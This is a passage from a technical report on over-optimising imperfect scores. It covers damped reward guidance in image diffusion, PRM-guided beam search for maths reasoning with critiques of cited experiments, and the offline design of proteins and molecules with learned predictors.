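For g = σ = 1, the strength starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 halfway and 0.89 at t = 0.8, and ends at 1. This schedule exactly cancels the excess push in the Gaussian case if the variance is the same in every direction. A constant reduction cannot cancel it exactly. With gσ² = 1, lowering g until the mean is right leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%. For real images nobody knows the appropriate σ, so the user has to tune it.

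Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image, while damping made the scene very blue but kept the artist and the candles. With a reward for brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the picture and damping did not. Damping used an eighth of the computation per step to match or beat guidance with eight samples. The evidence is mostly example pictures for a few prompts, and the blueness and brightness rewards are deliberately crude. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, gave similar results, but its own errors may have added to the overshoot.

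Damping does not help when the good images are of a different kind from the one being generated. Suppose the base model produces two well-separated kinds of image equally often, and the reward is 0 for one kind and −R for the other. The reward is flat within each kind, so a nudge based on any finite number of samples has no direction, and half the images are still of the lower-reward kind. Exact guidance would produce the higher-reward kind with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gR)).

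Best-of-n compares finished images, so it can choose between the kinds, and it picks the right one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In tests that prompted FLUX.1 for a sign with particular words, best-of-n improved the reward far more than damping did. But n also has to suit the target. With gR = 1, exact guidance gives the right kind 73% of the time, best-of-2 75%, and best-of-8 over 99%.

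## Searching for a mathematical solution step by step

A written solution to a maths problem is a series of steps, so a search can score each step before the base model writes the next. Suppose a shop cuts a price of £50 by 20% and then raises it by 20%, and the problem is to find the new price. A correct solution might begin "After the cut, the price is £40" and end at £48, while a tempting wrong one begins "The two changes cancel out" and ends at £50.

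The scores, often between 0 and 1, come from a process reward model (PRM). Some developers train PRMs on steps that people have marked right or wrong, so the score estimates whether a step is correct. One such dataset has 800,000 marked steps. Others let a language model finish each partial solution several times and use the share of attempts that reach the right final answer as the label, so the score estimates whether the solution will succeed.

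Beam search uses these scores to decide which partial solutions to extend. With a beam width of 4 and four continuations of each, the base model writes sixteen candidates at every step. The search keeps the four with the highest scores, discards the rest and repeats until the solutions are complete. A beam width of 1 gives greedy step selection. If each partial solution gets only one continuation, the search has nothing to discard and amounts to best-of-n.

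### What pruning gains and what it loses

Discarding bad steps early can save a lot of work. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Only one complete attempt in 1,024 is then right on average, and the chance that eight attempts include a right one is less than 1%. With a perfect PRM, a greedy search that draws eight candidates per step succeeds 96% of the time and generates no more text than eight complete attempts. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees with the same contrast. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with length for best-of-n, but only polynomially for a form of beam search.

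The search by He and colleagues scores partial solutions by how probable the base model finds them, and uses a reward model only at the end. The guarantee requires the right partial solution to be more probable than every alternative of the same length. They construct a case that violates this condition, in which a beam of width 1 drops the right path at least three quarters of the time, however many samples the program draws.

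The loss is permanent because the search never extends a path it has discarded. In the shop example, suppose the search keeps the two highest-scoring of three openings. Two versions of "The two changes cancel out" score 0.85 and 0.84, and "After the cut, the price is £40" scores 0.80, so the search keeps both versions of the mistake. A perfect score at every later step would not bring the correct opening back, although the base model might still correct the mistake. The backtracking samplers described earlier avoid this permanent loss by deleting steps.

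Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the MATH problems in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*. A process reward model (PRM) gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one, so the search continued from the incorrect step.

### Two comparisons with unguided solutions

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions without pruning. The tests used GSM8K and MATH, with two 7-billion-parameter base models that are now old. The measure was coverage, the share of problems with at least one right solution in the pool, at equal numbers of finished solutions. Guided search was ahead when the pools were small, but its lead shrank as they grew, and eventually it fell behind. This happened both with PRMs and with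 outcome value models, which learn from final answers alone to predict whether a partial solution will succeed.

Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scores, which sometimes lead the search to prune every path that could still succeed. An invented example shows why this pruning matters more when both methods produce more solutions. Suppose each solution sampled from the base model has a 20% chance of being right, whatever the problem. Guided search finds a right solution to 90% of the problems with only four finished solutions, but it always fails on the other 10% because the PRM scores some mistake above the correct steps. Repeated sampling finds a right solution to 59% of the problems with four solutions, 89% with ten and 97% with sixteen, while guided search stays at 90%.

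Coverage is only an upper limit on accuracy, so a method with lower coverage may still return more correct answers. On the other hand, counting only finished solutions favours guided search, because it also uses computation on steps it discards.

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the answers that a program would return. Their baseline was best-of-8, which chose, from eight complete solutions, the one whose last step had the highest PRM score. They tested one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with its matching PRM on 23 sets of problems.

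| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 by last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |
| Any of 8 right (ceiling) | 79.8% | 82 |

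No step-by-step method beat best-of-8, and most of them generated far more text. More than tripling the candidates per step did not help greedy search. Neither did the researchers' own method, which keeps drawing candidate steps until the expected improvement in the PRM score no longer justifies drawing another.

Best-first search failed partly because it often didn't finish. It always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, and it reached a final answer only 53% of the time, probably because it kept returning to short openings that still looked flawless. One set of science and technology questions pulled down the average for Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 31.7% on that set, against 74.0% for best-of-8. Over the other 22 sets, Monte Carlo tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%, though Monte Carlo tree search wrote about eleven times as much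 text overall.

Unlike beam search, this form of Monte Carlo tree search uses only the scores of finished solutions, which were more reliable. The PRM's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was right near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problem sets unlike GSM8K and MATH, the PRM's training sets. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that step-by-step search does no better because it relies more on the PRM's least reliable scores. They did not report the accuracy of a single unguided solution, so the experiment does not show whether any search did worse than that.

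### A proposed limit on beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for how many candidates a search should compare at each step. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is right, that it is better than the others by D, and that every score carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s.

The right candidate's noise averages zero. The wrong candidates have n − 1 chances of a lucky error, and the largest of these averages about

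s × √(2 log(n − 1)).

If this bonus exceeds D, the best-looking wrong candidate scores higher on average than the right one. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the proposed limit on the useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(D²/2s²).

The limit is 2.6 candidates when D = s, 8.4 when D = 2s and 91 when D = 3s, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool. In the experiments, a beam of width k extended each of its k partial solutions k times, so the pool held k² candidates, or 16 for the widest beam (k = 4).

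Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers, a PRM and *perplexity*, on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including maths, medicine and logic. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, so low perplexity means high confidence. It requires no training because the base model can compute it for its own solutions. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

| Base model and score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
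|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

The baseline is a beam of width 1, which produces a single unguided solution. With perplexity scores and a beam of width 4, Llama lost 5.4 points against this baseline and Mistral lost 3.9, while Qwen hardly changed. With the process reward model (PRM), all three models gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points.

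These results fit the formula if D is small relative to s for perplexity and large relative to s for the PRM. But the researchers did not measure D or s for either scorer, so the experiment does not test the formula. They also did not run best-of-n with the same amount of computation, and it might have produced similar gains from the PRM.

They suggest a quick check on a scorer, which is to look at the margin between the two best candidates. When Mistral answered biology questions with perplexity scores, this margin was below 0.1 in 44% of selections, and in one of them a wrong path beat a right one by 0.009. But a small margin is only a warning sign, because both leading candidates may be right, and margins shrink in larger pools even when the scores are perfect.

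### Testing the limit

The formula asks whether the right candidate scores higher on average than the luckiest wrong one. A search can pass that limit and still be far better than choosing at random. When D = s, these are the chances that the right candidate has the highest score:

| Candidates, one of them right | Random choice | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% |
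| 64 | 1.6% | 11% |

The limit here is under three candidates, but with sixteen, the right one still scores highest about a quarter of the time, four times as often as by chance. A beam of width 4 keeps the right candidate if it ranks in the top four, which happens about 60% of the time.

Part of the problem is that the approximation overstates the bonus. For sixteen candidates it gives 2.33s, but the highest of fifteen Gaussian errors averages 1.74s. With exact averages, the limit at D = s would be four candidates.

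A more serious problem is the assumption that the pool contains exactly one right candidate, which makes every added candidate a wrong one. A base model that generates more continuations will normally generate more right ones too. If each candidate is right with probability 20%, and D = s as before, the highest-scoring candidate is right 56% of the time with 16 candidates and 80% with 256. Accuracy approaches 100% as the pool grows, because when the noise is Gaussian with the same spread for right and wrong candidates, the highest scores come almost entirely from right ones.

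Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is conservative, because several correct candidates or a wider beam would make it easier for a correct path to survive. They also say that a search beyond the limit should do worse than a single sample, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions.

### Why independent noise cannot explain a fall below unguided sampling

An earlier section showed that choosing among finished answers using a score with independent noise is never worse on average than picking one at random. The same holds for choosing step by step. As in the previous section, let v be the base model's true chance of success from a partial solution, and let the score be v plus fresh noise that is independent of v and has the same distribution for every candidate.

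If the base model writes the next step unguided, v may rise or fall, but its average stays the same. For example, a partial solution with v = 0.4 might lead equally often to one with 0.6 and one with 0.2. A greedy search draws several such continuations and keeps the one with the highest score. By the earlier theorem, the continuation it keeps has an average v of at least 0.4, so the average v cannot fall at any step. A finished solution has v = 1 if its answer is right and v = 0 if it is wrong, so the search is right at least as often as a single unguided solution.

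The same inequality holds for wider beams. Swapping the noise of two candidates shows that the better one is at least as likely to stay in the beam, so pruning cannot lower the average v of the surviving paths. The argument also works if the score is any increasing function of v plus noise.

If a search really does worse than unguided sampling, the errors in its scores must therefore depend on the candidates. Usually the scores are biased, for example towards fluent but mistaken steps. Independent noise cannot cause the losses of Llama and Mistral, which Dalal and colleagues attribute to noise in perplexity. These losses may also be partly due to chance, because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

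Fadeeva, Li and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of bias in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026). They used a small Qwen maths model, a beam of width 5 and five continuations per path. One version of the search multiplied the PRM's estimates of how likely each step was to be correct. Another used a model that predicted whether the partial solution would lead to the right answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

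| Method | MATH | Science | Common sense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided solution | 70.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Majority vote of five unguided | 75.2 | 59.0 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| The same search, ending in a vote | 78.4 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 |
| Beam search, predicted success | 80.1 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

Scoring by step correctness helped on MATH, which resembles the PRM's training data. On the science questions, it reduced accuracy from 56.0% to 44.8%. Chance cannot explain this drop, since standard errors were below one point, and independent noise cannot explain it either.

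Fadeeva and colleagues point to steps that are correct but make no progress, such as restating the problem. A PRM that scores correctness rates these steps highly, so a search that maximises its scores can stall. This is misspecification in this report's terms. Searching by step correctness also produced about 60% more text than searching by predicted success, which is consistent with stalling.

Pruning does not seem to have caused most of the loss. When the program took a majority vote among the finished solutions in the beam instead of returning the top-scoring one, science accuracy rose to 62.1%, higher than with a vote among five unguided solutions. This suggests that right answers had often survived the pruning but did not get the top score. One possible reason is that a product of step scores tends to be higher for shorter solutions. Three steps that each score 0.95 have a product of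 0.86, while ten steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.82.

Widening the search made this worse. On samples of 100 problems, beam search that ranked steps by correctness lost accuracy as the beam and the number of continuations grew together. The decline began at a width of about three on science questions and about five on olympiad problems. On MATH, beam search stayed competitive.

### How failures compound over many steps

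A step-by-step search makes many selections, and each one can lose the right path. Joo and Klabjan analyse this in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and treat a greedy search as lost once it selects one that is not viable. If the chance of losing the path at step t is at least δ_t, the chance of still being on a viable path after T steps is at most

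(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T).

If a search has a 5% risk of losing every viable path at each step, it still has a viable path after ten steps 60% of the time and after twenty steps 36% of the time. A wider beam lowers the risk, because the search loses every viable path only if higher-scoring wrong candidates fill the whole beam.

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable. If each continuation is viable with probability 10%, a pool of four contains no viable one 66% of the time, and a pool of sixteen only 19% of the time. But the larger pool also has more wrong candidates that could get a lucky score. Joo and Klabjan warn that extra candidates may therefore bring little benefit. In the calculation above, which assumes independent Gaussian noise and a constant share of right candidates, the benefit outweighs the harm. Their warning is more relevant when the PRM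 is biased, because extra candidates then include more of the mistakes it scores too highly.

Compounding alone doesn't make guided search worse than unguided sampling, because mistakes compound there too. A base model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets ten steps in a row right only 11% of the time, so a guided search that survives 60% of the time is a large improvement. Mistakes are also less final than the formula assumes, because a language model can correct a wrong step later. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts almost every partial solution as viable.

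Song and colleagues derive a similar result in which accuracy falls in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose one step in ten includes a candidate unlike the PRM's training data, the search chooses wrongly at half of those steps, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Over ten steps, the expected chance of success is 10 percentage points lower than if the search always chose correctly.

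### Keeping partial solutions that differ

Beam search is most fragile when it fills the beam with near-copies, because they probably share the same scoring error. Joo and Klabjan's *maximin* rule penalises such similarity. From N candidates it selects m partial solutions that maximise

(sum of their scores) − B × √(sum of K_ij over all pairs).

K_ij is the similarity of partial solutions i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum counts each pair in both orders and also includes each solution's similarity to itself, which is 1. The program computes similarity from the PRM's internal representations of the texts. The constant B sets how large the scoring errors might be.

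The penalty comes from a worst-case calculation. It assumes that the PRM makes similar errors on similar partial solutions and that B limits the overall size of the error function. The total error of a selected set is then at most B times the square root in the formula. Subtracting this bound from the total score gives the lowest true value the set could have, and the rule selects the set where this value is highest.

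In the shop example, suppose the two versions of "The two changes cancel out" have similarity 1 to each other and 0 to the correct opening, and B = 0.1. Keeping both versions gives a value of 0.85 + 0.84 − 0.1 × √4 = 1.49. Keeping the higher-scoring version and the correct opening gives 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.1 × √2 = 1.51. Maximin therefore keeps the correct opening, which ordinary beam search discards. With a beam of width 1, the penalty is the same for every candidate, so the rule cannot help greedy search. It also cannot correct a bias that affects dissimilar solutions equally.

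Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small base models and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. Best-of-N wrote N solutions, while both guided searches kept N/4 partial solutions and extended each four times. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Base model and N | Greedy decoding | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 70.4% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
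| Qwen, 64 | 70.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi, 16 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi, 64 | 45.8% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin beat best-of-N in all four settings, while ordinary guided search did so in only one. At N = 16, maximin took only 0.27% longer than ordinary guided search. Across four sets of problems, maximin was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings.

The paper's headline average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search is relative and comes in large part from very hard problems on which every method did badly. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, Qwen's accuracy at N = 16 rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a relative gain of 88% that amounts to seven more right answers in 90 attempts. The paper also reports one AIME result inconsistently, with Phi's accuracy at N = 64 rising from 6.7% to 13.3% in the text but from 7.8% to 8.9% in the table.

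### Adding noise to the scores

Joo and Klabjan tested how unreliable scores affect the two guided searches by adding independent Gaussian noise to the PRM's score for each step. They used Qwen and 100 problems drawn at random from MATH-500. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from each method's noise-free result.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Ordinary guided search | Maximin |
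|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −12.7% | −1.4% |
| 3.0 | −16.9% | −5.4% |

Slight noise (standard deviation 0.1) raised the accuracy of ordinary search from 71% to 73%. Joo and Klabjan suggest that the noise stopped the search from relying on tiny differences in score. That is possible, but the gain is only two problems out of 100.

The paper says that without noise maximin solved 79% of these problems and ordinary search 76%, but then gives 71% as the starting point for ordinary search. The percentage drops it reports fit starting accuracies of 74% for maximin and 71% for ordinary search. With those starting points, ordinary search would have fallen from 71 problems solved to 62 and 59, and maximin from 74 to 73 and 70. Maximin would then have lost one problem where ordinary search lost nine. This difference is probably real, but a sample of 100 problems is too small to measure it precisely.

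The noise was also weaker than the figures suggest, because a solution's score was the average of its step scores. Averaging over ten steps reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 1.0 to about 0.32.

The experiment does not test maximin's assumption about errors that similar solutions share, because independent noise differs even between near-copies. Such noise also cannot make a search do worse than unguided sampling when the underlying scores rise with the chance of success. A test closer to the failures on science questions would add an error that raises the scores of a particular kind of step, such as restating the problem.

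### Relying less on a single score

Some methods try to detect unreliable scores. Song and colleagues run the PRM several times with random parts of its network switched off and measure how much the scores vary. In their example, the standard deviation was about 0.18 for the wrong step that scored 0.85 and 0.03 for the correct one that scored 0.76. Their search re-evaluates promising but uncertain steps. They report that it was more accurate than other guided searches on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME.

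They also prove that losses don't have to grow in proportion to the number of steps if a program averages more and more of these scores. The theorem assumes that the average is unbiased, so it covers only errors that averaging removes. Their selection rule includes a bonus for uncertainty, but this doesn't affect the choice because every candidate at a given step gets the same bonus.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports worse results for a different method with the same name. This method trains a separate model to predict when the PRM's scores are unreliable, and draws more continuations at those points. The predictions were good on data like the training data, but the search only matched ordinary beam search with instruction-tuned models and did worse with reasoning models.

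Other methods choose steps partly at random. Yu and colleagues tried random selection to rely less on the score. In Fadeeva and colleagues' method, the base model proposes one step at a time, and the program accepts it with probability w^α, where w is the product of estimated step correctness and predicted success. With α = 10, the program accepts a step with w = 0.9 about 35% of the time and one with w = 0.8 about 11% of the time. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

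The search with random acceptance averaged 63.1% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 60.8% for a beam search that used the same two scores and also ended in a vote. With step correctness alone, the averages were 61.8% and 57.0%, so random acceptance helped even with the score that had badly hurt ordinary beam search.

How a PRM is trained also affects whether a wider search helps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several PRMs in a beam search of width 4 with four, eight or twelve continuations per path. A PRM trained on both step labels and final answers performed best overall. With twelve continuations and the larger of two PRM sizes, it did 4.9% better than a model trained on final answers alone, on both MATH500 and questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which a program guesses for each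 step, did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

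## Designing molecules and proteins with a learned predictor

The searches in the last section chose among steps written by a language model, so even their bad choices looked like mathematics. A program that designs proteins is often not limited in this way and can change any letter of a sequence. It usually has to evaluate the result without making the protein, because laboratory tests are slow and expensive.

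Researchers call the standard set-up *offline model-based optimisation*. A program fits a predictor to a fixed set of past measurements, such as the brightness of about 52,000 variants of a fluorescent protein. An optimiser then alters sequences or molecules to raise the predicted value, without receiving any new measurements until it has finished. The predictor is the proxy, and the true objective is the value a laboratory would measure.

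### Why the optimiser leaves the data

A predictor's error grows with distance from its data even in the simplest case. Suppose the predictor is a straight line fitted to 100 measurements with noise of standard deviation σ, taken at points x with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard error of the line's height at x is

σ × √((1 + x²)/100).

This is 0.1σ in the middle of the data, 0.22σ at x = 2 and about σ at x = 10. If the true relationship is a curve, misspecification adds a bias that usually also grows with distance from the middle.

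Neural networks behave similarly. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) studied GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They trained 100 networks on the same measurements of variants with one or two mutations, changing only the random initial weights. The networks' predictions were very similar within two mutations of the natural protein. Beyond that, the predictions differed more and more, and some were too extreme to be credible.

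The optimiser ends up in such regions because the errors there are large and the candidates are numerous. If 55 positions of a protein can change, it has about half a million variants with two mutations and about 2 × 10²³ with ten. Suppose 1,000 designs near the data each have a true value of 0, and their predictions have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.1. Another 1,000 designs far from the data each have a true value of −2, and their errors have standard deviation 1. The highest prediction averages 0.3 among the near designs and 1.2 among the distant ones, so the optimiser almost always returns a distant design with a true value of −2. A random pick from all 2,000 would average −1. *WingBench* (2026), a test of programs that design aircraft wings, likewise describes the predictor's error as varying most away from the data, where optimisation pushes the designs.

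In an example from DNA design, *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that predicts how heavily ribosomes, which make proteins, load onto a 50-letter sequence. The highest value among its 280,000 measured sequences was 0.73, but the network gave 0.78 and 0.86 to sequences of only A or only T.

Drug designers see similar failures with docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. In a search for molecules that bind LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, *Cache* reports that the score favoured tetrazoles, rings with four nitrogen atoms. They appeared in 6,117 of the 10,000 best-scoring molecules, and in a larger share at the very top. As one remedy, it discusses taking some candidates from just below the top, which works much like quantilisation. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes generators that add long,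 flexible carbon chains. The chains raise the docking score by making extra contacts with the protein, but they also make the molecule harder to produce and less able to enter cells.

### An experiment with control classifiers

Renz and colleagues (2020) tested whether optimisers exploit the quirks of a single predictor. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeated the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022) and challenged its interpretation.

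Renz and colleagues used public data on three drug targets: EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers, JAK2, an enzyme involved in blood disorders, and DRD2, a dopamine receptor. The datasets had 842, 667 and 842 molecules, of which only 40, 140 and 59 were active. The researchers split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers:

- The optimisation classifier learned from the first half, and its score guided the search.
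- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score for a molecule was the share of trees that classified it as active. All three classifiers were about equally accurate on ordinary tests.

Three optimisers then raised the optimisation score: a genetic algorithm that mutates and combines molecules, a neural network that writes molecules as text and retrains on its own best results, and a particle swarm that moves through a compressed map of molecules. Both control scores ended much lower than the optimisation score, and in some runs they fell as the search went on. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimisers had exploited features specific to one classifier or to its half of the data. They advised stopping the search when the control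 scores stop rising. However, a data control needs molecules that could otherwise have trained the main classifier.

Langevin and colleagues measured how much the classifiers disagreed before any optimisation. They held out a tenth of each dataset and added close chemical relatives of those molecules to get smoother estimates. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the optimisation and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average for all three targets. For EGFR, the highest optimisation scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, while the data control scores for the same molecules were below 0.2.

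Selection alone produces such a gap. If two classifiers' scores are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, molecules that score three standard deviations above the mean on one will average only 1.5 above the mean on the other, even without any optimisation. To see whether this could explain the whole result, Langevin and colleagues took held-out molecules with optimisation scores similar to those of the generated ones and used their control scores to compute the range that should contain 95% of such scores. The control scores in the experiment never fell below that range.

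They also built two cases in which the classifiers agreed from the start. For JAK2, they used more trees and required at least three molecules at the end of every branch, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise single molecules. For another enzyme, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. In both cases, the gap between optimisation and control scores nearly disappeared.

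If Renz and colleagues are right, a classifier can look reliable on held-out molecules and still fail when an optimiser searches for molecules it scores highly, so the search needs limits. Langevin and colleagues argue instead that a developer can detect the problem before the search starts and fix it with better data or a less flexible predictor.

Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that the reply does not rule out exploitation. On EGFR, no held-out molecule scored above about 0.6, so generated molecules that scored higher had nothing to be compared with. In the two new cases, the optimisers also started from held-out molecules instead of a random sample from a large public database, and staying nearer the data may have closed part of the gap. Agreement between the classifiers also does not show that they are right, because very similar molecules in the two halves of the data can lead both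 classifiers to make the same mistakes. Some molecules generated for ALDH1 were poor drug candidates, with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, even though the control scores rose along with the optimisation score.

### Training the predictor on the optimiser's own proposals

A *conservative objective model* is a predictor that learns to give lower scores to the designs an optimiser would propose. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train it as follows. They take designs from the dataset and change each one in 50 small steps, each in the direction that most raises the current prediction. This is gradient ascent, and its end points are the proposals. They then adjust the predictor f to reduce

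½ × average of (f(x) − y)² over the data + α × (average f over the proposals − average f over the data),

where y is the measured value and α sets the strength of the penalty. As the predictor changes, so do the proposals, and the two steps alternate throughout training. At the end, the optimiser starts from the best design in the dataset and again takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has corrected the predictor.

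A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the predictor could take any value for each kind of design. If a kind makes up a share d of the data and a share m of the proposals, the formula is smallest at

f = y − α(m/d − 1).

With α = 0.1, a kind of design that makes up 1% of the data but 20% of the proposals gets a score 1.9 below its measured value, while one that makes up 10% of the data and 5% of the proposals gets a score 0.05 above it. Where there are no data, the formula would push the score down without limit. In practice, the network's smoothness prevents this, as does the cap that Trabucco and colleagues enforce on the difference between the two averages by adjusting α during training.

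With a large enough α, and under assumptions about smoothness and training, the average prediction for the proposals is provably no higher than their average true value. This prevents overestimation on average but does not ensure a correct ranking, because a predictor that gave every proposal an absurdly low score would also satisfy the bound. Too large an α also keeps the optimiser from moving beyond the training data.

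### Keeping designs close to known molecules

A program can also ignore predictions for unfamiliar designs. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) reward a design only if its Tanimoto similarity to the nearest training molecule reaches a threshold. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two molecules with 40 features each, 30 of them shared, have a similarity of 30/50, or 0.6.

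Choosing the threshold is difficult when a drug has to satisfy several predictors trained on different molecules. Strict thresholds may leave no molecule that is similar enough to every predictor's training data, and loose ones offer little protection against unreliable predictions. DyRAMO, a program by Yoshizawa and colleagues, runs a design search with one set of thresholds, then scores the set by multiplying a measure of its strictness by the average reward of the best tenth of the designs. It uses the scores to choose the next set.

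For EGFR drugs, the program chose thresholds of 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability in the body and 0.43 for passing through membranes. Many of the resulting molecules contained a ring structure typical of known EGFR drugs, and one was an approved drug that the researchers had removed from the training data. Without thresholds, the search also reached high predicted values, but its molecules were far from any known EGFR drug. The rediscovered drug is the best evidence for the method, because the predicted values come from the same predictors that guided the search. It also illustrates the drawback of the restriction, since a search confined to familiar molecules cannot find a very different drug.

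### Benchmarks with a second predictor as the judge

*Design-Bench* (2022), the standard collection of tasks for comparing these methods, notes that even simple methods do comparatively well. Trabucco and colleagues tested conservative models on seven of its tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one, so it could do well even if most of its designs were worthless.

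On Ant, where the task is to design the body of a four-legged robot, the best design from plain gradient ascent scored 0.293, well below the 0.565 of the best design already in the dataset. Conservative models were the only method to beat the best known design on all seven tasks. Their average score was 0.985, against 0.852 for the runner-up, which used gradient ascent on the average prediction of an ensemble. On a task with DNA sequences of only eight letters, plain gradient ascent scored slightly higher than conservative models (0.977 against 0.945), perhaps because no sequence there is very far from the data.

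About half of the lead in the average comes from one task, Hopper, where the goal is to find settings for a neural network that controls a hopping robot. Later papers leave this task out. *ExPT* (2023) reports that the task's scores do not match the values in its dataset, and *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) attributes the problem to a bug. Without Hopper, the average lead over the runner-up falls from 0.13 to about 0.08.

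On three of the seven tasks, another trained model supplies the "true" values because nobody can measure every new design. This model, usually called an oracle, has the same weaknesses as the predictor. *ExPT* dropped the superconductor task because the oracle's values correlated only weakly with the measured ones. On the fluorescent protein task, eight of the ten methods in Trabucco and colleagues' comparison scored either 0.864 or 0.865, so the task hardly separated them.

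Surana and colleagues tested how much the rankings depend on the oracle. They compared 12 design methods on the fluorescent protein, retraining the oracle with five random seeds, and three different methods came first across the five seeds. When they replaced the oracle with one of a different architecture, a method that had come last rose to second place. On the 50-letter DNA task, BootGen came first with every seed, but fewer than 30% of its designs passed a basic check. The check required properties such as the share of G and C letters to fall within the middle 99% of values in the measured sequences. Such a check can expose implausible designs, but it can't show that a design works.

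*Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) compared using a statistical predictor to choose which protein variants to evaluate with choosing them at random. In one setting on a hard version of the fluorescent protein task, the best variant found with the predictor scored 0.284, while random picks from the same kind of pool reached 0.300. That difference is small and may be chance. When the program adapted the pool of candidates as it went, guided choice had the better average on all four tasks. These scores also came from a neural network, so neither result shows which variants would work in a cell.

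### Designs made in the laboratory

Fahlberg and colleagues made their GB1 designs and measured them in yeast cells instead of scoring them with an oracle. They used eight predictors, including a linear model, several kinds of neural network and two ensembles of 100 networks. One ensemble scored each design by the median prediction and the other by the fifth percentile, a cautious score that 95% of the networks exceed. For each predictor, the researchers made 41 designs at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 mutations, all with high predicted binding.

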